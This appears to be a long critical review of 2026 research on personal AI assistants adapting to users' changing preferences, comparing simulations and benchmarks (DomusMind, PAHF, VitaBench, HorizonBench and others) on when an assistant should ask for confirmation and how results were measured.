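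This is an odd way to model autonomy tolerance. A person who dislikes being bypassed may gladly say yes when the assistant asks first, as the students who wanted to preview an email did. In DomusMind, lower tolerance makes the user refuse more often even when the assistant asks, and acting without asking does no harm if she would have approved. In the front-door calculation, drift would lower *p*, and there would be no penalty *k* for failing to consult her.

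The assistant learns from the user's answers and complaints. If it asks, she answers truthfully. Otherwise she may complain, and is more likely to if it acted against her wishes, didn't do something she wanted, or tried to act but the device failed. An assistant that does nothing therefore still gets some evidence in the simulation, although in a real home it might get none.

### Four policies

Xu and colleagues compare four policies, or rules for choosing a response:

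- The fixed rule has no user model. It asks at a constant rate and otherwise executes the proposal.
- The frozen policy uses one-time personalisation.
- The online policy uses continual personalisation and asks when it is uncertain. A threshold, *τ*, controls how readily it asks.
- The informed policy knows the user's true *α* and *π* at every step. Xu and colleagues call it the oracle.

They also describe a policy that prompts a language model for each decision without keeping a user model, but their table of results doesn't include it.

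A response succeeds if the device carries out an action the user would have approved, or if the assistant doesn't act when she would have refused. A violation is a privacy-sensitive action that she would have refused, and violations are counted per 100 sensitive proposals. Xu and colleagues average success over a moving window, and recovery time is how long this average takes to return to 90 per cent of its level before the drift. For runs in which the user later returns to her original preferences, forgetting is the difference between success before the drift and success late in the run.

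### Results when only preferences change

The table gives averages for strong preference drift, with *τ* at 0.5 for the online policy.

| Policy | Success | Before drift | After drift | Confirmation rate | Violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 13.05 |
| Frozen | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 10.57 | 43.38 |
| Online | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 19.82 |
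| Informed | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 14.48 | 54.03 |

The online policy has the highest success, and its average success is as high after the drift as before. The frozen policy's average falls from 0.69 to 0.26. Xu and colleagues conclude that updating the user model and asking when uncertain gives the most robust adaptation, and they claim in their poster that this approach offers the "best robustness–burden trade-off".

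The last column makes that claim doubtful. It adds up penalties for questions, delays, violations, attempted actions, retries and waiting time, and the fixed rule has the lowest total. The total is an incomplete measure of burden because it doesn't penalise failing to do something the user wanted, so an assistant that did nothing could score zero. But the online policy does need many more questions to achieve its lead. Per 100 proposals, it asks 57 more than the frozen policy and succeeds 22 more times. Many of those questions must concern lights and cooling, where answering may take the user as long as pressing the switch.

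The fixed rule also has fewer violations than the online policy. It has none, so it probably asks about every sensitive proposal, and these may well be the quarter of proposals it asks about. A designer who mainly wants to keep the assistant from unlocking the door against the user's wishes could have it always ask first, without a user model.

### How much of the lead comes from asking

DomusMind's design favours asking the user, because no other response can do better on this measure of success. She answers truthfully and the assistant obeys, so asking fails only if she approves the action and the device then fails. Acting without asking would also have failed in that case, and so would doing nothing, because she wanted the action. A policy that always asked would therefore have no violations and at least as much success as any policy in the table, but Xu and colleagues don't include one.

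The online policy almost always asks for confirmation, and does so four times as often as the frozen policy. Its lead therefore comes partly from having a current user model and partly from asking more often.

The published averages give a rough idea of how much the extra questions could explain. The online policy asked the user about 76 per cent of proposals but succeeded on only 64 per cent, so on at least 12 per cent the user must have approved and the device must have failed. A policy that always asked would therefore succeed on at most 88 per cent of proposals, and on at least 64 per cent because it can't do worse than the online policy.

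To match the online policy's confirmation rate of 0.76, the frozen policy would have to ask about 70 per cent of the proposals it now decides on without asking. If those proposals were chosen at random, its success would rise from 0.42 by 70 per cent of the gap between that and the always-asking level, to somewhere between 0.57 and 0.74. The online policy's 0.64 lies inside that range, so the overall success figures don't show whether updating helped once the number of questions is taken into account.

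One defence of the online policy is that updating helps it decide when to ask. After a few refusals, its belief about the user should become less certain, and it should then ask more questions. This may explain some of the extra questions, but the policy also asks often when preferences don't drift. It asked on 79 per cent of proposals in a setting where only the devices changed.

The online policy was also ahead before the drift, at 0.80 against 0.69 for the frozen policy. Its lead grew from 0.11 to 0.54 after the drift, which is the best evidence in the paper that updating helps. Even this is ambiguous, because Xu and colleagues report only one confirmation rate for the whole run, and the online policy may have been asking the user to confirm nearly everything by the time the user had changed.

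### Why knowing the user's preferences was not enough

The informed policy does worse than one that has to infer the user's attitudes, even though it is given them exactly, because they provide only the probability that she will approve. If that probability is 0.71 and the assistant unlocks the door without asking, it acts against her wishes 29 times in 100. Asking her would show whether she approves in each case.

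Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to this randomness and to device failures. The difference in how often the policies ask can explain why the online policy does better, but device failures can't, since an approved action is just as likely to fail whether or not the policy asks first. When preferences stayed constant and only devices changed, the informed policy never asked, and it had 25.43 violations per 100 sensitive proposals. Its success was 0.43, below the fixed rule's 0.55.

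This also suggests that the informed policy's decision rule was poor. With the front-door values, an assistant that knew *p* was 0.75 would ask before every unlocking. The paper doesn't state that rule. The informed policy's score is therefore not an upper limit on what an assistant could achieve with perfect knowledge of a user's preferences, and the online policy's higher score doesn't mean that inferring preferences works better than knowing them.

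### Wide spreads and missing details

Recovery times vary so much between runs that they don't separate the policies.

| Policy | Average hours to recover | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 143.6 | 117.1 |
| Frozen | 115.2 | 129.8 |
| Online | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Informed | 38.0 | 46.0 |

For three of the four, the standard deviation of the recovery time is larger than the average. Xu and colleagues don't state how many runs they averaged, but every recovery time they report is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be for whole hours averaged over five runs. With so few runs, the 33-hour difference between the online and frozen policies could easily be due to chance. The difference in overall success, 0.64 (standard deviation 0.03) against 0.42 (standard deviation 0.10), is much more reliable.

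Recovery time also favours policies that did badly to begin with. The informed policy counts as recovered when its success returns to about 0.50, while the online policy has to return to 0.72. Some policies may also recover without learning anything. In the runs with both kinds of drift, Xu and colleagues report that the fixed and frozen policies remained misaligned until the user's original preferences, which those policies were still acting on, came back after about 320 hours.

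In every row of the results table, the forgetting score equals success before the drift minus success after it, apart from rounding, so it adds no information. The definition of forgetting, however, refers to a later period. The frozen policy has the highest forgetting score, 0.44, even though a frozen model can't forget anything.

The online policy's averages are also hard to reconcile. Its success was 0.80 both just before and after the drift, but only 0.64 overall. Xu and colleagues define the post-drift figure as covering every step after the drift. Unless the policy did extremely badly in its first few days, that figure probably covers a shorter period. The claim that the policy recovered fully depends on which period was used.

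A more important problem is that the frozen policy's violation rate is 10.57 in all three settings, including the one in which the user's preferences never changed. If drift had made its unlockings unwelcome, the rate should have been higher in the other two. Perhaps all the violations came before the drift, or perhaps the table contains an error. Either way, the results contain no evidence that a frozen user model led to more unwelcome unlockings after the user changed, the danger the simulation was meant to examine. The standard deviation of 14.54 also means the violations were concentrated in some runs. The frozen policy's success probably fell because of ordinary actions such as switching on lights.

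Xu and colleagues explain how drift enters the simulation and what the assistant observes, but they don't give the online policy's update rule. Their description fits both a policy that drops old evidence after two refusals and one that averages over the whole record, and these would behave very differently after an abrupt change. The paper also omits the length of the runs and the weights in the approval formula. Without these details and the update rule, other researchers can't reproduce the table from the paper alone.

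DomusMind's designers describe it as a controlled stress test, not a calibrated copy of a real household. They chose the size and speed of the drift. Among users of coding agents, average tolerance appears to rise with experience instead of falling.

### When the devices fail as well

In a separate setting, the user's preferences stay the same, but the devices fail and go offline more often and respond more slowly. Xu and colleagues call this tool drift. The online policy's success fell from 0.78 before the change to 0.57 after it, since better knowledge of the user doesn't make the devices more reliable.

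In the mixed setting, the user and the devices change together.

| Policy | Success | After drift | Confirmation rate | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Frozen | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 10.57 |
| Online | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Informed | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 14.48 |

After the drift, the online policy still has the highest overall success, but it leads the fixed rule by only 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.12 respectively. The online policy now asks the user about nine proposals in ten. By the same reasoning as before, the user approved and the device failed in at least 30 per cent of all proposals, which is a third of the questions she answered.

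The online policy's confirmation rate may have risen because device failures lead to complaints. If the assistant tries to unlock the door and the lock jams, the simulated user may complain. A program that counts complaints as disapproval would treat this as evidence that she didn't want the door unlocked, and its estimate of her preferences would become less certain. Xu and colleagues describe the online policy too briefly to confirm this, but it would explain why the policy asked for confirmation more often when devices failed than when only the user changed.

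An assistant could avoid the mistake by recording separately whether the user wanted an action and whether the device carried it out. It should then ask less about a failing device, because approval brings a benefit only if the device works. If the lock works with probability *r*, asking is worth *rpb* − *a*. At *p* = 0.6, *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, that is 0.4 with a perfect lock and −0.02 with a lock that works three times in ten. In the second case, the assistant should stop asking about the door and tell the user that the lock needs repair.

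### Success at equal confirmation rates

Xu and colleagues also ran the online policy with different values of *τ* and plotted its success against its confirmation rate. As *τ* rises, the policy asks for confirmation more often, its success typically increases, and its violations fall almost to zero. They suggest that designers use this curve to choose a setting based on how many questions a household will accept.

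Most of the rise occurs because the simulated user's answers are always correct and settle the case, and the user never gets tired or approves out of habit. Studies of language-model agents find that asking questions helps less reliably. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which used airline and retail tasks, average success rose from about 15 to over 21 per cent as agents were allowed more questions, then levelled off or declined. The paper suggests that redundant exchanges clutter the agent's context and disrupt its reasoning. In one *PersonaCUABench* (2026) experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to ask at least one question in computer tasks for varied simulated users. The share of runs with a question rose from 38 to 100 per cent, but average task completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change within the margin of error.

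DomusMind plots a curve only for the online policy. A second curve for the frozen policy would separate the effect of updating the user model from the effect of asking for confirmation. If the online policy succeeded more often at the same confirmation rate, the difference would come from its more current user model, including its better choice of what to ask about. The two curves must meet at a confirmation rate of 100 per cent, because the user then decides everything and the user model has no effect. At 76 per cent, the assistant decides alone on only 24 proposals in 100. Updating should matter most at low confirmation rates, which people are also most likely to tolerate.

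Such a test should also include policies that always ask and never act. After tolerance falls sharply, the user refuses many proposals, and an assistant that did nothing would succeed each time she refused. The single success score combines unwanted actions avoided with welcome actions taken, so it would be useful to report the two separately for each policy.

Other researchers have made similar comparisons, though not for changing preferences. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, simulated 180 users who each gave an assistant ten tasks, such as booking travel or buying gifts. The assistant could ask about preferences it didn't know and reuse the answers. When it asked about everything it could, the total value of the completed tasks rose from 6.29 to 7.26, but deductions for effort and disclosure of private information reduced this to 4.92, which was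 worse than asking nothing. Their method, which estimates how useful an answer will be over later tasks, asked between three and four questions per user and reached 6.76 after deductions. Randomly chosen questions, limited to at most the same deductions for each user, reached 6.23.

For the same amount of asking, whether it was worthwhile depended on which questions the assistant chose. But the simulated users never change their preferences, so their answers never go out of date.

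*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer template for the missing test. Zhang and colleagues limited eight language models to one, two or three optional questions per customer-service task. The models kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Within the same limits, the researchers then had each agent check its proposed questions against a record of the user's earlier answers. This reduced the burden on the user by another 13 per cent with little loss of reward. When the agent reviewed its questions without such a record, reward and the estimated value of the questions both fell at equal burden. The same design could compare an updated record with a frozen one if the user's preferences changed between tasks.

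Their measure of burden is also more detailed than a confirmation rate, because it adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. When two conversations had the same number of questions, the measure matched human judgements of which took more effort 75 per cent of the time. DomusMind gives every question the same weight, whether the assistant asks about a hallway light or about letting a stranger in.

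Researchers can also hold the success rate constant and compare how much help each method needs to reach it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) did this with robots that plan using language models. Its method needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the alternatives to reach the level of task completion that the user had specified. For DomusMind, the equivalent result would be the number of questions that a frozen and an updated user model each need to succeed on, say, 60 per cent of proposals.

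### A simulated home with a published update rule

Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, compare two ways of using past choices in a home assistant, and they publish their rule. AdaHome runs a small language model on a cheap computer and responds to commands such as "movie night". After the user confirms or corrects what it plans to do, it stores the command, the date and which devices were on. For a new command, it finds up to ten similar ones and gives each a weight:

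*w* = *S*³ · e^(−0.1*t*)

*S* is how similar the two commands are, and *t* is the age of the earlier one in days. A choice therefore loses half its weight in about a week. The probability that a device should be on now is the weighted share of past cases in which it was on.

Suppose a user has the lights off for three movie nights in a row, then wants them on every evening after that. The estimated probability that the user wants the lights on is 0.46 after two evenings with them on, and 0.57 after three. If the assistant acts on whichever choice is more likely, it switches to lights on after the third.

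Lim and colleagues tested AdaHome on 30 scripted sequences of eight commands each. The preference stayed the same in some sequences, changed briefly and then returned in others, and changed permanently in the rest. AdaHome adapted to all the permanent changes, after 2.6 commands on average, and returned to the original preference after 80 per cent of the brief ones. The alternative, which looked up similar past choices and added them to the language model's prompt, adapted to 30 per cent of the permanent changes and returned to the original preference after 10 per cent of the brief ones.

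Both methods went through the same sequences, so the gap reflects how they used the evidence, not how often they asked. It suggests that updating a user model can fail badly when the assistant retrieves old and new preferences together and leaves the language model to reconcile them. Lim and colleagues didn't test a frozen user model. Their results also don't cover an assistant that acts unasked, such as one that unlocks a door, because AdaHome waits for a command.

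## Simulated users who answer questions and correct mistakes

An assistant can learn that a user's preferences have changed by asking before it acts or by being corrected afterwards. PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback), a method for language-model agents published in February 2026, uses both. The two were tested separately on simulated users whose preferences change. PAHF's agent waits for a request, such as "Bring me my favourite drink", so the tests measure how well it follows changing tastes. They don't cover users' tolerance for an assistant acting on its own or their sensitivity about privacy.

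### How PAHF revises its notes

PAHF keeps short written notes about each user, such as "Avery prefers herbal tea". When a request comes in, it retrieves the notes most similar to it and has the language model condense them to what matters for the task. If the notes make clear which drink to bring, the agent brings it; otherwise, it asks one question first.

Both the answer and any later correction can change the notes. The language model first checks whether the feedback contains anything personal, so that a "thanks" isn't saved. If it does, the model shortens it to a note, and the program looks for the most similar existing one. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the model merges the two notes and the result replaces the old one. Otherwise, the program adds the new note. If the threshold is too high, the program may keep both "let the couriers in" and "keep the door locked".

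Merging can also lose information. The merge prompt is for a single summary that includes both the old and the new information, which suits an added condition better than a reversal. A separate prompt is therefore used to check whether the feedback signals a change of preference, with phrases such as "but now" as clues. In one of the designers' examples, the notes list herbal tea as the user's favourite and iced tea for when the user is thirsty. After the user switches from herbal tea to coffee, the agent retrieves only "coffee". The merge may have deleted the condition about thirst, or the agent may have left it out when condensing. An assistant that lost "couriers only" in this way would have to learn it again from another mistake.

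### Why a confident agent needs corrections

The PAHF paper also includes a mathematical analysis of how many mistakes each kind of feedback prevents. Suppose there are *T* tasks and the user's preference changes *K* times. An agent that asks only when in doubt won't ask if its notes seem to settle the answer. If it also ignores corrections, it behaves the same way whether or not the preference has changed, and its errors grow in proportion to *T*. An agent that corrects its notes after the first mistake makes at most one mistake per change, or *K* in all.

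The proof of the first result uses two possible actions and one change of preference at a random moment. By task *t*, the change has happened with probability *t/T*. The agent is therefore wrong with probability *t/T* if it follows the old preference, and 1 − *t/T* if it follows the new one. Even if it always chooses the action less likely to be wrong, it is wrong about a quarter of the time on average. Over 1,000 deliveries, that is about 250 errors, compared with at most one for an agent that learns from corrections.

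Questions solve a different problem. Let *γ* be the share of tasks in which the notes leave real doubt. An agent that never asks makes errors in proportion to *γT*. If each question has *m* possible answers that divide the possibilities evenly, *k* questions reduce the chance of error on such a task to at most 1/*m*ᵏ. With both kinds of feedback, the expected number of errors is at most of the order of:

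*K* + *γT*/*m*ᵏ

With 1,000 tasks, *γ* = 0.2 and *m* = 3, one question per doubtful task leaves at most 67 errors from doubt, and two questions leave at most 22. The designers' formula for making this term negligible gives seven questions per doubtful task, or 1,400 in total. The analysis counts only errors, not the burden of answering questions, so it can't show whether a user would tolerate that many. In the experiments, the agent could ask at most one question per task.

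The case for corrections also assumes that a confident agent never asks again. An agent that asked again on a schedule would discover the change without being corrected. An agent that allowed for drift would also discover it, because it would become less confident in an old note until it considered the task doubtful. Halfway through the period in the proof, this agent would estimate a 50% chance that the user had changed, and it would ask. The result therefore applies to agents that treat their notes as permanently true.

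### Tests before and after a change

The experiment has four phases. The agent first learns from feedback, then takes a test without feedback, relying on its notes. The users' preferences then change, and the agent repeats the learning tasks with feedback before a second test. In household tasks, 40 simulated users ask the agent to fetch something or put something away, and the agent chooses among four options. In shopping tasks, each of 20 users wants one of three products, or none if every product has a feature they reject. Language models play the users, except that a fixed rule judges the purchases. In the main experiments, the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

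| Agent | Household, before (%) | Household, after (%) | Shopping, before (%) | Shopping, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

These figures come from the PAHF paper's tables. Its text gives 67.9 and 70.5 per cent as household scores after the change, but the main table lists them as scores before the change, as does an appendix table that repeats its figures.

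In household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand fell from 54.1 to 35.7 per cent when preferences changed. The agent with no memory rose to 44.8 per cent, because the new preferences were easier to guess. The ask-only agent had led it by 22 points and now trailed it by 9, so the outdated notes did more damage than the fall in its own score suggests. Once the ask-only agent had written a confident note, it rarely asked again, even though it kept making mistakes. The same reversal occurred when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o as the agent or as the simulated user.

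The agent's prompt encouraged this with an example in which the agent fetches a Coke without asking because a note lists Coke as the favourite. The experiment didn't include an agent that sometimes asks whether an old note is still right, so it shows the danger of trusting notes completely but is weaker evidence about asking in general.

The household change was also extreme because it reversed all of the users' beliefs. Someone who wanted herbal tea when drowsy, for example, now wanted an energy drink. If the ask-only agent did as well as before on unchanged preferences, a rough calculation from the table suggests that its notes would be worse than none overall only if about 70 per cent or more of preferences had changed. Few people change that much at once, so old notes will usually help on average. They will still cause mistakes about whatever has changed, and a mistake about something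 like the front door could matter more than the average benefit.

In shopping, the ask-only agent did much better than the one without memory, even after the change. Products have several features, so the ask-only agent may still have had reason to ask about one feature when it already had a note about another. All three agents with memory scored far higher in the second shopping test than in the first, so these results don't isolate the effect of drift.

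After the change, adding questions to corrections made almost no difference in household tasks and raised the shopping score by 3.4 points. Questions mainly helped prevent early mistakes, before the agent had any notes. Preventing them still matters for actions such as unlocking a door, where even the first mistake may frighten the user.

None of the four agents had a strictly frozen user model, because the ask-only agent could still revise its notes whenever it asked a question. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026), which reuses PAHF's tasks among others, includes a frozen version of its method, FABLE. In a matched comparison, the full version earned a higher average reward than the frozen one, though according to the paper, the results don't show that one version is best on every measure.

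### When corrections are missing or misleading

PAHF's limit of one mistake per change holds only if the user corrects every mistake. If she corrects each one with probability *c*, the agent makes an average of 1/*c* mistakes before it learns of a change, and *K*/*c* over all *K* changes. A user who mentions only a fifth of her objections would put up with an average of five unwanted unlockings each time she changed her mind. If she never complained, the number of mistakes would again grow with *T*.

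The simulated users also give unusually clear corrections. In the designers' example, the user tells the agent that herbal tea used to be the favourite and that coffee now is. This gives the agent the new preference and rules out both a passing mood and an initial misunderstanding. In shopping, the feedback identifies the exact feature that was wrong. A real user might only say "Not that one", and with four options to choose from, the agent could then make three mistakes after each change before it found the right one.

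Users sometimes complain even though their preferences haven't changed. PAHF filters out remarks with no personal content, but its designers acknowledge that it has no explicit way to handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. The tolerant user from the earlier calculation objects to one unlocking in twenty for temporary reasons. Unless her words showed that the objection was temporary, PAHF would rewrite its note, lock out the next courier and need a second correction to undo the change. Over 1,000 deliveries, this would add nearly fifty mistakes even if her preferences never changed. The change-point test described earlier would raise only two or three false alarms over the same period, but it would take longer to detect a real change.

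*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) gives some evidence of how imperfect feedback affects agents that choose tools for simulated users. For an agent with a written user profile, total regret (the shortfall from the best possible choices) rose by about 5 per cent when half the feedback was missing, and by about 6 per cent when some of it was wrong. These losses are small, but the program dropped feedback at random, whereas people's silence depends on whether the mistake mattered and whether they can safely object, which the domestic workers in Jordan often couldn't. The experiment also tested missing feedback and changed preferences separately, although a missing correction does most harm just after preferences change.

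### Longer records and a perfect user model

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates slower and messier change than PAHF, whose users reverse their preferences all at once. Its 56 users have 819 tasks between them, such as ordering food or booking hotels. The average user has about 2,100 recorded events over more than four years, and about a fifth of the recorded behaviour is misleading, such as an order placed for someone else. Preferences change about 48 times per user, sometimes without the user saying so. Three-quarters of the changes add a new preference, which needn't make any old note wrong. The rest remove or alter an existing one.

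The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, completed 50 per cent of tasks when it could read the whole record. It completed 45 per cent when it relied on a summary that it rewrote after each batch of events, and 43 per cent when it searched the record for relevant passages. Strict marking partly explains the low scores. In a published example, an order had to meet seven criteria, and failing any one meant no credit. An agent that met each criterion nine times in ten would pass 48 per cent of such tasks.

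Chen and colleagues write that most models did worse with memory than with the full record, but their table shows about half doing slightly better with the rewritten summary. The clear losses were among the strongest models. A summary may help a weaker model by removing irrelevant events, while a stronger model can use details that the summary leaves out.

Scores generally fell from a user's first task to her tenth. Chen and colleagues attribute this to longer records and to errors that build up in memory. More preferences have also changed by the later tasks, and the averages don't separate these causes.

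One simulated user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March 2027. Three months later, the search still returned her spicy orders from 2026 first, whereas the rewritten summary recorded the switch. Even an up-to-date user model doesn't help if the agent fails to find the relevant part of it. The search-based agent's published failure involved a preference that had never changed. The user ordered only from shops rated at least 4.3, but the search didn't retrieve this rule, so the agent bought her dessert from a shop rated 4.0.

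*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found a different weakness in assistants that keep their memory in files. File memory raised their score for following a preference change from 11.2 to 25.4 per cent, but lowered their score for telling two contexts apart from 21.8 to 14.4 per cent. The assistants applied a preference stated in one context to the other. For example, an assistant that learns to stop letting strangers in at the front door might also keep the couriers out.

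Chen and colleagues also gave models the user's true current preferences for each task. Claude models averaged 46.0 per cent when they had to infer preferences from the full record and 51.2 per cent when they were given them. DeepSeek models rose from 44.1 to 52.7 per cent. Knowing the true preferences closed less than a sixth of the gap to a perfect score, so better updating could gain only a few points on this test unless the models also became better at applying what they know.

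The models did worst on tasks that required the agent to ask for missing information, with Claude models averaging 27.4 per cent and DeepSeek models 27.8 per cent. In one such task, a simulated user who wants strong coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon orders coffee for a meeting without giving the time. The agent should ask when the meeting is, but Chen and colleagues found that agents often went ahead without the information they needed. An agent that stores such a preference correctly can still choose the wrong coffee because it doesn't recognise which condition applies.

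### A separate agent for the user model

If one agent struggles to do a task and keep track of the user, a designer can split the work between two agents. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only updates a theory-of-mind model of the developer. The second agent has three levels of memory: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session, and an overall profile of the developer. When the coding agent consults it during a task, the second agent reads the profile, looks up earlier sessions if necessary, and suggests what the developer probably wants. It revises the profile after each session.

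Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 software problems with deliberately vague instructions. They derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions, and GPT-5 played the developers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the paired agents solved 59.7 per cent of the problems, while a coding agent with no user model solved 18.1 per cent. The paper's abstract and results section both give these figures, but its introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent.

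Access to past sessions alone did not produce this gain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single agent that searched the old sessions solved 14.4 per cent, fewer than the 18.7 per cent it solved without them. In a preliminary test with Claude Sonnet 4 on 100 problems, a single agent handling both the code and the user model solved 27 per cent. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the user model to a separate agent, though the preliminary test was smaller than the main one.

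Knowing how a developer communicates may also have helped the agents obtain technical facts. The simulated developers had the full description of each problem, but some would answer only the first question, and some would answer questions only before work began. An agent that knew this could ask its most important question first. The gain in solved problems may therefore come from both better knowledge of preferences and better access to information about the bug.

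The simulated developers' preferences stayed the same, so the study compares having a user model with having none. It doesn't show whether revising the profile would keep it accurate if a developer's habits changed.

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74 per cent of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12 per cent after changes. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers don't claim that the system made the developers more productive. Acceptance is weaker evidence than it looks, since Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt. But the developers could at least have rejected a suggestion based on an outdated preference before the agent acted.

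### Users who lose patience

PAHF's simulated users answer every question, however many the agent has already asked. Zhou and colleagues' simulated developers are more realistic, because some ignore extra questions or rate the agent lower for asking too many. A person checked 30 of these ratings and largely agreed with them (correlation 0.86). Zhou and colleagues still warn that simulated users may know too much and comply too readily.

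An irritated user may also say "yes" just to stop the questions, and the assistant would then save a preference she doesn't hold. Her answers may change from day to day, whereas PAHF's users follow a fixed profile until the experimenters replace it. VitaBench's records include short-lived interests and cancelled orders, but the person behind them still has a definite set of preferences that count as correct in the scoring. A real user may not have made up her mind, in which case there is no correct answer to score against.

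A simulated user can't stop using the assistant. A real user might disconnect the lock after the assistant unlocks the door a third time against their wishes, and the assistant would then receive no more corrections. A simulation could include this by making each mistake or needless question raise the chance that the user leaves, and by counting the welcome actions lost afterwards. Early mistakes would then count for more than they do in PAHF's error count, and asking before the first unlocking would be more valuable.

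## Tests of language models on months of conversation

PAHF's simulated users told the agent what they now wanted whenever they corrected it. Real users may mention only what has happened to them. For example, a woman who has told her assistant to let couriers in at the front door may later mention a burglary in her street without telling it to stop letting them in. The assistant could then be wrong to follow her old instruction, even if it remembers it perfectly.

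Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to distinguish remembering what a user said from inferring that her preferences have since changed. Inferring a change requires a model to recognise that a later event has made her statement outdated and to work out what she wants instead. The benchmark's November 2026 revision has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each of whom has talked to an assistant for six months. Each user's conversations are, on average, about as long as a 400-page book.

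### From stories to a three-step plan

A program sets each simulated user's preferences and when they change, and language models then write conversations to match. The program therefore records the intended answer to every question, which nobody has for a real user. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate Li and colleagues based on their 13-week survey. When preferences change, two to five connected ones change at once. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating any new preferences, although later conversations sometimes express them.

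The user in the paper's worked example is Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, she turns to the assistant after a breakup. She wants it to listen and not lecture, likes its image of craftsmen patiently restoring a temple mural, and asks for more stories like that. Over the next two months, a fire damages her restaurant, the community helps rebuild it, and she receives a national heritage award. According to the program's record, by November she wants step-by-step plans instead of stories when she needs support.

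On 4 December, she is preparing for a live radio debate about a rezoning plan and asks the assistant for "a confidence jolt". The model being tested has to choose one of five replies:

- a scene in which a lone campaigner walks to City Hall, script in hand (her old preference)
- three points to make in the debate, to write on a card and rehearse (the correct answer)
- a series of questions for her to reflect on
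- quick tips about posture, pauses and where to look
- sympathy and an invitation to take a breath

All five would suit the moment, so the model needs to know what she prefers. But the example shows how hard it is to define a correct answer. She asked for stories when she was grieving, and she is now preparing for a debate. A careful reader might conclude that she likes stories when she is sad and plans when she has work to do. In that case, her preferences depend on the situation and may not have drifted.

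### How often models chose the old preference

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models, including GPT-5 at 13.5 per cent, scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

These very low scores are probably due to how the researchers selected the questions. They tested five models on 45,006 candidate questions without the user's full history, and kept only those that all five got wrong. This removed more than 90% of the candidates. If the models had guessed at random, about a third would have survived, so the situation or the wording of the replies must often have revealed the answer. A model that ignores the history and picks the most suitable-looking reply will do worse than chance on the remaining questions, because the filter removed those where this works. The scores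 therefore don't estimate how often an assistant would fail a real user, for whom the obvious reply may well be right.

To isolate the effect of outdated preferences, Li and colleagues compare accuracy on changed and unchanged preferences. The 25 models averaged 25.1 per cent on changed preferences and 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. Of the wrong answers, 29.2 per cent followed the old preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences and followed the old preference in more than a quarter of its wrong answers.

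Both effects are small. At this error rate, the models chose the old preference about three extra times in 100 answers. They also got nearly three-quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors are unrelated to drift. The results depend on which language model wrote the conversations and questions.

| Model that wrote the questions | Number of questions | Wrong answers that follow the old preference | Accuracy gap on changed preferences (points) |
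|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% | −2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% | −2.5 |

The accuracy gap is similar in all three sets, but the tendency to choose the old preference comes almost entirely from the questions written by o3, an OpenAI model. On the other three-quarters of the test, the models chose the old preference about as often as they would have if they had spread their errors evenly across the wrong answers.

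The filter may also hide part of the effect. It keeps questions on which some wrong reply was attractive even without the history, and the 25 models may have chosen that reply instead of the one matching the old preference. When Li and colleagues relaxed the filter so that only three of the five models had to be wrong, the old preference accounted for 54.3 per cent of wrong answers, but the accuracy gap was still only 2.5 points. The old preference seems to affect which wrong answer a model gives more than how often the model is wrong.

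### One added sentence

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to infer changes. Li and colleagues gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In one version, the models read the user's full history. In another, they read only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. A third version added a sentence in which the user stated the change.

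| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Reading only the relevant conversations, which were typically about a twentieth as long as the full history, didn't raise either score. Losing the evidence among unrelated chats therefore doesn't fully explain the models' errors. The added sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11.

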